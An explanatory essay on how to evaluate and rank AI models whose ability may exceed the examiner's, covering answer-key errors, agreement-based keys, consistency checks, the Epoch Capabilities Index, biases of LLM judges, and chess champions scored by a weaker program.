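A test can also ask for something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable without clashes or a counterexample to a conjecture. The examiner doesn't need the answer, only a program that can check it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, calls this difference in difficulty a "generator–verifier gap" and lists several drawbacks of relying on it. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. Even when there is one, the checking program may contain errors or accept a close numerical match that isn't a proof.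 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, withdrew two problems from such a benchmark in July 2026 because their checking programs would have missed correct solutions. Between 10% and 40% of that benchmark's problems may have no solution of the required form.

Adamczewski and Bloom instead ask for formal proofs, which a computer can check. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A model may prove or disprove each one. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none.

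Those four zeros are limited in the opposite way to a perfect score, because any sufficiently low ability would produce them. The test shows that GPT-6 Astra could do something no examiner had done, but it doesn't rank the other four models, whose abilities may differ widely. The score also mixes mathematical ability with skill at writing formal proofs, and a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before formalizing it.

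By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may have been trained on those solutions, so Epoch AI suggests comparing such models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. This makes the test shorter and probably harder as the training cutoffs get later.

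Tests built from problems that people have already solved become too easy to separate strong systems sooner than tests built from unsolved ones. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses problems with existing human solutions, and in its October 2026 round no solution was longer than 12 pages. Thirty experts marked the answers from five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved 9 of the 10 problems and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Because the best system missed only one problem, the round could not have measured how much better a much stronger system was.

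The remaining option is to ask about events that nobody can look up yet. The examiner needs no special knowledge of politics or sport but has to wait, because nobody can mark a forecast until the event is decided, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A common scoring rule penalizes the squared error, so a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the probability they believe.

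Luck makes forecasting a slow test. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's average penalty is only 0.01 lower, and the difference takes about 340 independent questions to reach two standard errors. Forecasting also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than 50% on a fair coin.

### When the key is wrong

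Strong candidates can be more accurate than the answer key, even when the examiners believe they know the answers. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the original set.

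Errors in the answer key distort ability estimates more at the top of the scale than in the middle. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of the 100 questions in the earlier example. A candidate who never makes a mistake scores 95%, so its estimated ability is 2.9, whereas a perfect score would give an estimate with no upper limit. Candidates whose true ability is well above 2.9 all get estimates close to that figure. A candidate who repeats the examiners' mistakes can score higher than one who is always right.

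Strong candidates can also help find errors in the answer key. If several of them independently give the same answer and the key has a different one, it makes sense to check the key. Statisticians have extended this idea to methods for marking a test without a key.

### Working out the key from agreement

Suppose three people answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. The examiner doesn't know any of the answers, only how often each pair of people agrees:

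- A and B agree on 74% of the questions.
- A and C agree on 66%.
- B and C agree on 62%.

Write p for the share of questions a person gets right, and let c = 2p − 1. This makes c equal to 0 for someone who flips coins and 1 for someone who is always right. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a little algebra gives

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = c × c′

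where c and c′ belong to the two people. For the three pairs, the left-hand side is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's c, which is 0.64. So A's c is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The accuracies then give an answer key. If A answers yes to a question and B and C answer no, A's record gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes. B's and C's records give odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 for no, which multiply to 9.3 to 1. The question is almost a toss-up, although a majority vote would have chosen no.

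The agreement rates would be the same if A were right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The method therefore depends on the assumption that most people do better than chance, as does a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

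Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version of the method in 1979, using doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients as an example. It takes the most popular answers as a provisional answer key, estimates how often each doctor errs against that key, and then revises the key to give more weight to the more accurate doctors. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the 1980s A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory, which uses similar algebra to identify which members of a community know most about its customs, for which an outsider has no answer key.

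Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012) added question difficulty in *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*. In their model, a person's chance of knowing an answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, as in item response theory. People who know the answer give it, and the rest pick an option at random. The computer estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the answer key together. They report that the model could infer all three when tested on completed questionnaires from a standard IQ test.

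Multiple-choice questions make it easier to infer the answer key from candidates' responses, because people who don't know the answer spread their guesses across the options, while people who know it choose the same one. An expert's answer can sometimes be accepted even when nobody else chose it, if the other answers are spread out and the expert has done well on other questions. But hard questions often have a tempting wrong answer. Suppose ten ordinary candidates and one expert answer 100 questions. On 80 of them everyone is right, and on the other 20 the expert is right but the ten ordinary candidates all choose the same wrong answer. If the inferred key follows the majority on those 20, the ordinary candidates score 100% and the expert scores 80%, when their true scores are 80% and 100%.

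This failure matters more for measuring ability beyond the evaluator's own than for ordinary exams. The best candidate stands out on the questions where it disagrees with everyone else, and the method is most likely to mark its answers wrong on those questions.

Shared errors can distort the estimates even when no expert is involved. If B in the three-person example is replaced with a copy of C, A is still right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. B and C now agree on 100% of the questions, and each agrees with A on 66%. The algebra gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%, because it assumes that B and C make errors independently. Language models trained on overlapping text, or built from one another's outputs, are unlikely to be exact copies, but any errors they share push the estimates in the same direction.

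Including some questions with known answers, sometimes called a gold set, provides an outside check on who is accurate, and Bachrach and colleagues found that it improved the inferred answer key. But if the examiner could answer all the gold questions, they mostly show who is reliable at the examiner's level. Questions whose answers are known by construction would be better, provided that skill at them carries over to the rest of the test.

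### Looking for contradictions

A person who can't say which of two answers is right may still see that they can't both be right. Fluri and colleagues used this idea to test superhuman models. The tester picks a set of related questions whose true answers must satisfy some simple rule, and checks whether the model's answers satisfy it. For instance, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it didn't, the tester could tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong.

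They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, which rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four rules that an amateur can understand. The evaluation should stay the same after swapping the colors of the two sides, or after playing a move when it is the only legal one. Rotating the board shouldn't change it either if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The evaluation also shouldn't change much after the program's own recommended move.

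| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colors swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to zero. Having Leela examine eight times as many positions per move cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling, so the failure rates in the table depend on how the tester searches.

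Language models did worse on their own tasks. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to release a defendant after the researchers added a crime to their record.

One way to measure how badly forecasts contradict each other is in money. If a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whatever the weather. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the error by the largest profit that such a trader could guarantee. It treats the forecaster as a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. The two rain forecasts would guarantee the trader about 4 cents for each dollar the market maker puts up to back the market, and the paper counts 1 cent or more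 per dollar as a failure.

A contradiction proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but a model can pass every check and still be useless. A chess program that evaluated every position as a draw would satisfy all four of the rules above. So consistency can't replace a rating, even though stronger versions of Leela were also more consistent. Consistency checks work better for looking for mistakes in a candidate that other evidence has already shown to be strong.

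### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The best-known use of item response theory in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI created to compare models over longer periods than any one benchmark can cover. It uses the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of a question and the share of correct answers in place of the probability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered less than a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had taken both easier and harder benchmarks to connect them all. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can therefore be placed on the same scale even though no single test is suitable for both.

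Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale therefore needs two fixed points. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The index doesn't use release dates, company names or computing power. It gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate.

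The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at that level should score 50% on either. But ARC-AGI has a steeper slope: to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain only 13 ECI points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that level, but it becomes uninformative sooner as they improve.

Epoch AI notes that the index, like Elo, has no maximum. In practice, it can measure ability only up to the level of the hardest benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, and fewer of these remain. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which leaves about one of its 43 problems unsolved.

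When a model scores 94%, each question provides less than a quarter of the information it provides at 50%. On a benchmark of 300 questions, moving from 94% to 98% takes only 12 more correct answers but counts as much in the formula as moving from 50% to 76%, which takes about 77. A few mistakes in the answer key or a few lucky guesses can therefore shift a top model's rating as much as a real improvement would.

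In August 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 on the index, with an uncertainty range of 158.4 to 170.3, which extends 9 points above the estimate and only 3 below it. The much older GPT-4o was at 129.3, with a range of 127.0 to 133.3. Distance from the fixed points probably explains part of the difference, but a shortage of hard benchmarks would produce the same pattern, because high scores rule out low abilities much better than they rule out very high ones.

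Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores, adjusted to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on everything would have no rating until somebody wrote harder tests. Ho and colleagues also think their fit overstated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had yet done well on them.

A single number per model also can't represent the cycles and specialties that caused trouble in games. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark, and that several did worse on one involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better. People fit the scale even less well than models do, because some tests are trivial for humans and hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by giving each test-taker four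 abilities instead of one. A high position on the index doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models on the ECI still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

### Asking for the right answer every time

Another way to spread out the top models' scores is to keep the questions easy and mark them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an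 average of 86%.

The stricter rule separated the models' scores far more than the lenient one, which gives credit for at least one success in four. Among twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while lenient scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%.

Some of this spread is only arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each try and its errors are independent, it will succeed four times in a row 89% of the time. Counting errors would rank such models equally well. But a model that always fails the same 3% of tasks and never fails the rest also averages 97%, and it would still score 97% under the strict rule. The two models would suit different jobs, since users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail.

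Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selects for weaknesses, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The examiners could answer every question themselves, so the exam measures only how reliably a model does what most people can do. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Much of the regained range therefore reflects how well the models read pictures.

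## What a mistaken judge does to a ranking

When a task has no answer key and no rules that decide the winner, the result depends on a judge who is sometimes wrong. If the judge's mistakes affect all candidates equally, they shrink the gaps between the ratings but don't change the order. Mistakes that favor one candidate can reverse the order, even if there are fewer of them, and more verdicts from the same judge won't correct it.

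### Random mistakes

Suppose candidate A answers 90% of questions correctly, candidate B answers 70% correctly, and their successes are independent. Only A is right on 27% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3) and only B on 7% (0.1 × 0.7), so 34% of the answer pairs are discriminative. In the other 66%, both are right or both are wrong, and a judge who cares only about correctness has no reason to prefer either.

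In a discriminative pair, the judge picks the correct answer with probability c. In every other pair, the judge tosses a coin. A's share of wins is then

0.27c + 0.07(1 − c) + 0.33 = 0.40 + 0.20c

| Judge's accuracy in discriminative pairs (c) | A's share of wins | A's rating lead | Votes needed to separate A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70 points | about 200 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 35 points | about 780 |
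| 0.6 | 52% | 14 points | about 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column gives the number of votes a two-sided test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A judge with c = 0.6 is only slightly better than chance but can still put A first, given about 25 times as many votes as a perfect judge would need.

For any two candidates with accuracies a and b, the first one's share of wins is

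½ + ½(2c − 1)(a − b)

This holds even when the candidates tend to fail on the same questions, because the chance that only the first is right minus the chance that only the second is right always equals a − b. If c is above one half and the same for everyone, the more accurate of any two candidates wins most of their comparisons. If every pair is also compared equally often, the ratings follow the order of accuracy.

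The judge's mistakes do change the distance between the ratings. Lowering c from 1 to 0.75 halves A's lead, although neither candidate has changed. A's 70-point lead under a perfect judge also depends on the coin tosses. If the tester threw out the non-discriminative pairs, A would win 27 comparisons for every 7 it lost, a lead of about 235 points. Draws between chess programs shrink rating gaps in the same way.

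Having the judge look at each pair several times is usually a poor use of a fixed number of votes. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves this for finding the better of two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) from unreliable labels. A tester should collect one label each for as many samples as possible, rather than a majority vote on fewer. The same holds in the example above. With c = 0.6, a majority of three independent votes picks the correct answer in 65% of discriminative pairs. The tester then needs only about 2,240 pairs, but about 6,700 votes instead of 4,900.

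### A slight preference for one style

Now suppose the judge likes B's style and, instead of tossing a coin, picks B in 60% of the non-discriminative pairs. A's share of wins falls to

0.27c + 0.07(1 − c) + 0.66 × 0.4 = 0.334 + 0.20c

At c = 0.75 this is 48.4%, so B leads by about 11 points. The judge still picks the correct answer three times out of four when exactly one is correct, but those pairs are only a third of the total. The preference for B's style affects the other two thirds.

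More votes make the wrong order more likely. After 100 votes, B has about a 63% chance of being ahead. After 1,000 votes the chance is 84%, and after 10,000 it is above 99.9%. By then the margin of error is small, so B's lead looks well established. The unbiased judge with c = 0.6 would almost certainly have put A first by that point, despite making more mistakes in the discriminative pairs.

A less accurate judge needs less bias to reverse the order. A perfect judge of correctness (c = 1) would have to pick B in more than 65% of the non-discriminative pairs, but 58% is enough for a judge with c = 0.75, and 53% for one with c = 0.6. Less bias is also needed when both candidates are strong, because both are usually right. If A were right 98% of the time and B 94%, about 92% of the pairs would be non-discriminative, and picking B in just over 52% of them would put B ahead even with c = 1.

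Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine whether a better statistical model could remove such a bias. Let θ be the quality of an answer and x a feature of its style, such as how elaborate it is, and let β measure how much the judge likes that feature. The judge then responds to the difference

(θ_A − θ_B) + β(x_A − x_B)

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit leaves out the βx term, so what it reports as quality is really θ + βx. Estimating β as well doesn't solve the problem, because adding cx to every θ and subtracting c from β leaves every prediction unchanged for any number c. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether a judge just likes elaborate answers or recognizes that they are better.

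Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that the verdicts carried no information about β, even after they increased the number of comparisons per pool of answers from 240 to 6,320. Any estimate of β came entirely from the fitting method's assumption that style and quality are unrelated.

They tested this on pools of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, some with authoritative-sounding padding that added no content. Each pool had five fully correct answers. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the ordinary fit put only half of those five in its top five, and further comparisons didn't help. Correcting the fit by assuming that style and quality were unrelated, which was true by design in these pools, raised the share to 82%. On a set of news summaries where people had scored longer summaries higher, the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.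 Several stronger judges, including GPT-5.1, found all five correct answers without any correction, so a style bias in one judge is weak evidence that another judge has it.

A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to detect, because the tester can show each pair in both orders. The tester can separate style from quality in a similar way, by writing the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Both versions then have the same quality, so any preference between them must come from style. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues analyzed pools built this way, the verdicts did determine β. Trusted labels on some of the pairs can also separate style from quality. A tester who has only the competing models' finished answers and no trusted labels can't use either method.

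### Conditions that preserve the order

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives precise conditions under which a fallible judge's scores determine the true order. Its theorems cover judges who score one answer at a time, not judges who compare two. The theorems assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty is about the judge.

The main condition is constancy: the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for every candidate. Suppose the judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Let p be the chance that the judge marks a right answer as right, and q the chance that the judge marks a wrong answer as wrong. A candidate with true accuracy a then receives a judged accuracy of

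ap + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + a(p + q − 1)

If p + q is greater than 1, judged accuracy rises with true accuracy, and the order is correct. This second condition means that the judge does better than chance: it calls right answers right more often than it calls wrong answers right. The tester doesn't need to know p or q. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, for example, A's judged accuracy is 67% instead of 90%, and B's is 61% instead of 70%, so A still ranks above B.

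The result also holds for comparisons if the judge marks the two answers separately, prefers the one marked right, and tosses a coin when the marks are equal. In a discriminative pair, this judge picks the correct answer with probability (p + q)/2, which replaces c. Here that probability is 0.65, and A wins 53% of the comparisons.

A judge who reads both answers together may do better than this, but slightly different versions of the same two conditions apply. In discriminative pairs, the judge must be more accurate than chance and equally accurate whichever candidate is right. In all other pairs, the judge must be impartial. The judge who liked B's style did not meet the second condition.

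Constancy can also be relaxed a little. Vossler and colleagues show that the order can still be recovered if AI judges treat their own answers differently from everyone else's, as long as there are at least two judges and four candidates and the other conditions hold.

With three or more levels of score, constancy and better-than-chance judging are no longer enough. Suppose a judge gives 0 points for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one. The tester sees only the middle column of this table:

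| Candidate | Share marked wrong / partly right / right | True average if the judge never errs | True average if half of all wrong answers get full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% / 70% / 20% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 20% / 40% / 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the judge misses half of the wrong answers, perhaps because they are confident bluffs, and gives them 2 points. A must then have 20% wrong answers rather than 10%, and B must have 40% rather than 20%. This lowers B's true score more than A's, so A comes out ahead. Both explanations fit the marks exactly, and in both the judge treats the candidates alike and does better than chance. We could not determine which explanation is true even with unlimited further marking.

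This can't happen with two levels, because every candidate's mark depends only on the share of right answers. With three levels, a tester also has to know how the judge's different errors trade off. Some rankings are safe even without this knowledge. For example, if one candidate gets mostly zeros and another mostly twos, hardly any plausible judge would reverse their order.

Vossler and colleagues tested how much rankings on five benchmarks change when the judges' behavior varies more and more between candidates. On three of the benchmarks, the estimated rankings barely changed. On MMLU Pro, a test of professional knowledge, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86, respectively. MMLU Pro answers are only right or wrong, so even a two-level scale preserves the order only to the extent that judges behave the same way across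 candidates.

Standard margins of error don't include this uncertainty. On four of the five benchmarks, the 95% intervals from a Bradley–Terry fit contained the candidates' true ranks only 37% to 77% of the time. A fit that also allowed for unknown errors by the judge gave wider intervals, which contained the true ranks 74% to 100% of the time.

### Fair judges and different kinds of work

Even if the candidates' names are hidden and the judge treats identical answers identically, the judge may make different errors for different candidates because their answers differ. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) study this problem for AI agents in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The agents complete tasks through a series of actions, and the judge reads a record of those actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

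In an earlier analysis, three AI judges assessed agents that use the web. The judges recognized between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer tasks probably differ in other ways, but an agent that works in longer runs would lose credit either way.

Suppose A succeeds on 90% of tasks and B on 70%. All of B's runs are short, but half of A's successful runs are long. The judge passes 85% of successful short runs, 40% of successful long runs, and 10% of failed runs of either length. It then passes A on about 57% of tasks and B on 62.5%, so it ranks B above A.

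A tester might try to correct these figures by checking the judge against expert labels. If p₀ and q₀ are the judge's measured rates of recognizing successes and failures, the standard correction is

estimated success rate = (judged success rate + q₀ − 1) / (p₀ + q₀ − 1)

But if the expert labels came from short runs, p₀ is 0.85 and q₀ is 0.9. The correction gets B's 70% exactly right and gives A only 63%. Writing p and q for the judge's actual rates on a particular agent and a for that agent's true success rate, Ameur and colleagues show that the error is

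[a(p − p₀) + (1 − a)(q₀ − q)] / (p₀ + q₀ − 1)

A weaker agent ranks above a stronger one exactly when its error exceeds the stronger agent's by more than the true gap between them. Here B's error is 0 and A's is −27 percentage points. That difference of 27 points is larger than the true gap of 20, so B ranks above A.

In their own simulation with four agents, a correction of this kind never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs, even though it used the judge's exact average error rates. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer doesn't reliably help either. As in Condorcet's theorem, taking the majority makes errors more likely on the kinds of work the judge usually gets wrong, so it can increase the bias as well as reduce it.

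### When a weaker model supplies the key

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe a case in which the ranking reverses. The questions are yes-or-no, and a judge model's own answers serve as the key. Every candidate is strictly better than the judge, meaning it is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong.

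Suppose a judge correctly answers 60 of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Candidate A gets those 60 right and 30 others, for a true score of 90. A and the judge are both wrong on the remaining 10, so they gave the same answers and the judge marks A's mistakes as correct. A therefore agrees with the judge on 60 + 10 = 70 questions. Candidate B gets the same 60 right and 10 others, for a true score of 70, but agrees with the judge on 60 + 30 = 90, so the judge ranks B above A.

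| Candidate | True accuracy | Accuracy by the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the judge | 60% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 90% |
| A | 90% | 70% |
| A perfect candidate | 100% | 60% |

In general, a candidate's score under the judge's answer key equals the judge's own accuracy plus the candidate's error rate. More accurate candidates therefore score lower, which exactly reverses their ranking.

Both conditions from the previous theorems fail. The judge marks 60 of A's 90 right answers as right (67%) but 60 of B's 70 (86%), so constancy doesn't hold. It also marks every wrong answer as right, which makes it worse than chance. If the judge compared answers in pairs and preferred the one that matched its own, it would be wrong in every discriminative pair (c = 0), because whenever it knows the correct answer, both candidates know it too.

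The result depends on the candidates making no mistakes that the judge could catch, not on the judge's accuracy being low. Suppose instead that the judge is right on a random 60% of the questions, regardless of what the candidates do. A then agrees with the judge 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and B 54% of the time, so the order is correct. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with an artificial judge that gave the correct label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. This judge preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly.

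Real models lie somewhere between these cases. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier observations that a better classifier is mostly better question by question, which brings real models closer to the reversal case. When they graded the ten best models on MMLU against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which had 79% accuracy, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

More answer options alone wouldn't remove the problem. If A and B are both strictly better than the judge, and each one's wrong answers match the judge's only a third of the time, A gets 63% and B gets 70%, so the gap is smaller but B still leads. To favor A, the judge has to be right about some questions that B gets wrong.

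The reversal assumes that the judge learns nothing from the candidates' answers, but judges can often recognize success they couldn't achieve themselves. The reversal therefore doesn't apply to tasks where checking is much easier than doing. Remeli and Hardt's fairly weak judge ranked models well by comparing their answers, which is one sign that the assumption is often too pessimistic.

High agreement with experts, which developers often cite in defense of AI judges, doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose A answers 90% of questions correctly, B answers 70% correctly, and a judge grades each one's answers with 90% accuracy. If all the judge's errors on A are right answers marked wrong, A scores 80%. If all its errors on B are wrong answers marked right, B also scores 80%, and the 20-point difference disappears.

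Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of r guarantees the correct order of two candidates only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85% agreement reported for AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the scores must differ by more than 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the order of two models that are 2 points apart would take an agreement rate above 99% for each model. These are worst cases, and a judge often ranks candidates correctly at much lower agreement rates, but you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether it has. Trusted labels can be used to correct the judge's marks, but a judge less accurate than the candidate can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

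### Weighting the judges

With several judges, a tester can give more weight to the better ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. If s_A and s_B are the candidates' strengths, the chance that judge k prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_A − s_B)))

γ describes how sharply a judge separates the candidates, just as the slope of an exam question describes how sharply it separates students. The computer estimates the candidates' strengths and the judges' γs together, without an answer key. In one panel of eight AI judges, the estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. When two candidates are one unit of strength apart, the least discriminating judge prefers the stronger one 51% of the time, and the most discriminating judge 97%.

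This model suits random mistakes. In the A/B example, judges with c = 1, 0.75 and 0.6 produced gaps of 70, 35 and 14 points, so their γs are roughly in the ratio 10 to 5 to 2. An unweighted fit treats these judges as equally informative. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the unweighted fit's 95% intervals missed the true strengths more often as the data grew, while the weighted fit's coverage stayed close to 95%.

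The weights also brought the ranking closer to human preferences. In a test with ten AI judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, adding the weights moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996. Because those votes are verdicts too, the increase shows that the weighted panel agrees better with people but doesn't show that either is right.

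The same limit is built into the model. Multiplying every strength and every γ by −1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the verdicts alone can't distinguish a panel of good judges from one that is consistently backward. The method rules out the backward panel by requiring every γ to be positive. It then measures how well each judge fits the ranking inferred from the whole panel. The paper presents this fit "not as a measure of objective correctness."

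With only three judges, the model can already rank the wrong candidate first. One judge always picks the correct answer in discriminative pairs and tosses a coin in the rest, so A wins 60% of that judge's comparisons. The other two have c = 0.75 but pick B in 73% of the non-discriminative pairs, so B wins 60% of theirs. If each judge casts 1,000 votes, the model can't fit all three, because a positive γ for every judge means they must all favor the same candidate. The best fit puts B first and treats the two biased judges as informative. It gives the only judge who ranks the candidates correctly a γ close to zero, so that judge has almost no influence on the ranking.

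Xu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for shared biases, which are likely among AI judges. Estimating each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree doesn't avoid the problem, because that method needs their errors to be independent. Ameur and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of three real AI judges were clearly related, and two of those judges were built on the same model.

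Checking whether a judge is consistent doesn't show whether the judge is right, either. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar model and finds that the model's estimates of reliability correlate strongly with how well each judge avoids cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Avoiding cycles is a useful sign that a judge isn't answering at random. But a judge who always prefers the longest answer never produces a cycle, and if most of the panel shares that preference, the model will rate those judges as the most reliable.

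## Evidence that weaker judges can rank stronger performers

Whether a weak judge ranks candidates correctly depends on how its mistakes are distributed across them, which only experiments can show. Researchers have tested weak judges on world champions' chess moves, language models' answers and students' mathematics. The judges could often distinguish candidates whose performance differed widely, even when the judges could hardly do the task themselves. They were much less reliable when candidates performed similarly.

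### Scoring world champions with a weaker program

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, compared the 14 classical world chess champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. They used Crafty, an open-source chess program, to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from title matches between 1886 and 2006. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions.

*Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes the method, which scores champions on their moves and ignores who won. Starting at the twelfth move of each game, Crafty evaluated both the champion's move and its own first choice, in units of a pawn. If Crafty's choice came out at +0.60 and the champion's at +0.45, the champion's loss was 0.15 pawns. A champion's score is the average of these losses, so lower is better. The researchers left out positions where both moves came out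 more than two pawns up or down, because a player who is clearly winning often prefers a safe move to the strongest one.

José Raúl Capablanca came first, with an average loss of 0.101, just ahead of Kramnik with 0.107. Max Euwe (0.173) and Steinitz (0.226) came last.

Guid then varied the strength of the judge by changing how far Crafty looked ahead, from 2 to 12 plies, where a ply is one move by one side. In 1982 Ken Thompson had found that one extra ply could add more than 200 points to a program's rating. Yet Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places among the champions at every depth, even at two plies. Guid also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions for each player and ranked the players at every depth in each sample. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of these rankings.

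The champions in the middle were harder to separate. Only 48 of the 91 pairs had scores that differed significantly at the 95% level. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) therefore limit their conclusion to players whose scores differ significantly. They think a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would be unlikely to change the order of those players.

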